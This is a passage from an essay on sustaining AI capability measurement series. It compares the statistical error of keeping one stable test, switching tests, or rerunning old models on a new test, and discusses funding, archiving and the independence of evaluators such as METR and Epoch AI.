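Suppose an evaluator can afford ten evaluations over two years. As in the earlier worked example, horizons double every four months and each reading is typically off by half a doubling. The evaluator could run one stable test on ten new models at even intervals, or it could switch to a new test in the second year, with five models on each test and no link between the two tests.

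A third plan is to introduce the new test but evaluate only four new models a year, and to use the two remaining evaluations to run two old models on the new test, one from the beginning of the first year and one from the end. Plotting their scores at the models' original release dates extends the new test's record back almost to the start.

The slope error depends on how widely each test's readings are spread over time. The squared deviations add up to 475 for the stable test and 115 for the two unlinked tests. With reruns, the old test contributes 45 and the new one 277.5, for a total of 322.5.

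| How the evaluator spends ten evaluations | Slope error, doublings a month | 95% range around a doubling time of 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stable test | 0.023 | 3.4 to 4.9 |
| New test in year two, no reruns | 0.047 | 2.9 to 6.3 |
| New test in year two, two reruns | 0.028 | 3.3 to 5.1 |

The two reruns cost a fifth of the budget and remove most of the error caused by changing tests. Even if building the second test used up the money for two more evaluations, leaving three new models a year, the slope error would rise only to 0.030. A suite of month-long tasks would cost far more than two evaluations to build.

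The stable test gives the best estimate only if scores stay below its ceiling almost to the end. If its last two readings are useless, its slope error is 0.032, which is larger than the error of the plan with reruns. If the last four are useless, even the two unlinked tests give a slightly better estimate. METR's version 1.1 suite became unreliable for the strongest models just over three months after its release, so scores could well reach a stable test's ceiling within two years.

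None of the plans is good at detecting a change of pace. With the stable test, the evaluator would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a sudden doubling of the pace halfway through, and a lower chance of detecting smaller accelerations. The two plans with a new test have about the same statistical power, but a stretched scale can also look like an acceleration. The two reruns reveal a constant offset, but they leave the stretch uncertain by more than 40%, so the evaluator couldn't tell a modest acceleration from a change in the test.

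The new test adds information that the slope error doesn't measure. If it includes tasks that depend on judgement, the evaluator may find a weakness that ten more readings on the old test would have missed. The plan with reruns seems best for most evaluators in this position, unless they have good reason to think the old test will last.

### Protecting a series against a bad year

A funder could guarantee a small core of measurements and let the rest of the budget vary. Four evaluations a year, spread evenly over two years, give a slope error of 0.026, compared with 0.015 for monthly readings. That is a third of the work for less than twice the error, and at METR's speed it takes four to eight weeks a year. However, testing only four models a year can easily miss the one that set a record. A guarantee tied to a particular test also becomes poor value once models reach the test's ceiling,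 so it should include money for a successor test, which is the expensive part.

Multi-year grants and reserves can cover the months between one grant and the next, but they tie up money that could have paid for more urgent work. A funder who commits for five years also has less influence if the evaluator neglects the series. Investing a reserve also carries risks. Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI shares in a diversified portfolio so that it will have more money if AI becomes very important. If AI shares crash, the reserve shrinks, perhaps at the same time as donors who made their money in technology become less generous. The investments also give Epoch AI a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

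Overlap between old and new tests is the easiest thing to cut when budgets are tight, because rerunning old models produces no news. Full overlap would also take 31 to 62 weeks, since Costa's calculation requires about 31 models and each takes one to two weeks to rerun. METR reran 14 for version 1.1. An evaluator who can rerun only a few should choose models across a wide range of capability, and run them before retiring the old test or losing access to the models.

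Storing tasks and results costs little by comparison. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds more than 7,000 datasets from the old leaderboard. Because the models were open-weight, somebody could restart that series by rerunning a few dozen models, if the testing software still worked. Stored answers also let an evaluator correct a scoring mistake without running the models again.

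METR publishes enough data for outsiders to repeat its calculations, and both Fithian and ErnestScribbler did so in late 2026. But ErnestScribbler still had to ask for data showing which people had attempted which tasks. Researchers can use an archive to answer a question only if someone kept the relevant records. Measuring new models also requires the tasks themselves, but publishing those would let developers train on them. An evaluator can avoid that by leaving private tasks with a trusted institution, which then has to keep them secure and working.

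A second programme protects against the failure of the first and can catch its mistakes, but it is the most expensive option. METR has made it cheaper by releasing Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, which at least one government unit can use. But two programmes that use the same software share its faults, and two with the same donors can lose their funding at the same time. METR and Epoch AI both receive money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and they have built a benchmark together.

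If two programmes each have a 10% chance of losing their funding in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that both lose it that year is 1%. If half of each programme's risk comes from a shared funder, the chance rises to about 5%.

Funders can also influence what evaluators measure without altering the results, such as by giving a grant for tracking data centers. When Epoch AI considers a contract, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence and be able to publish the work, but the client still helps choose the question. OpenAI, for example, paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark that people use to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors.

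METR's rules against such influence are stricter. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, which excludes many people with both money and an interest in the subject. It still depends on the companies for free tokens and access to unreleased models. If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR could pay for them. Access is harder to replace, and donations can't give METR permission to publish what Anthropic redacted from its assessment.
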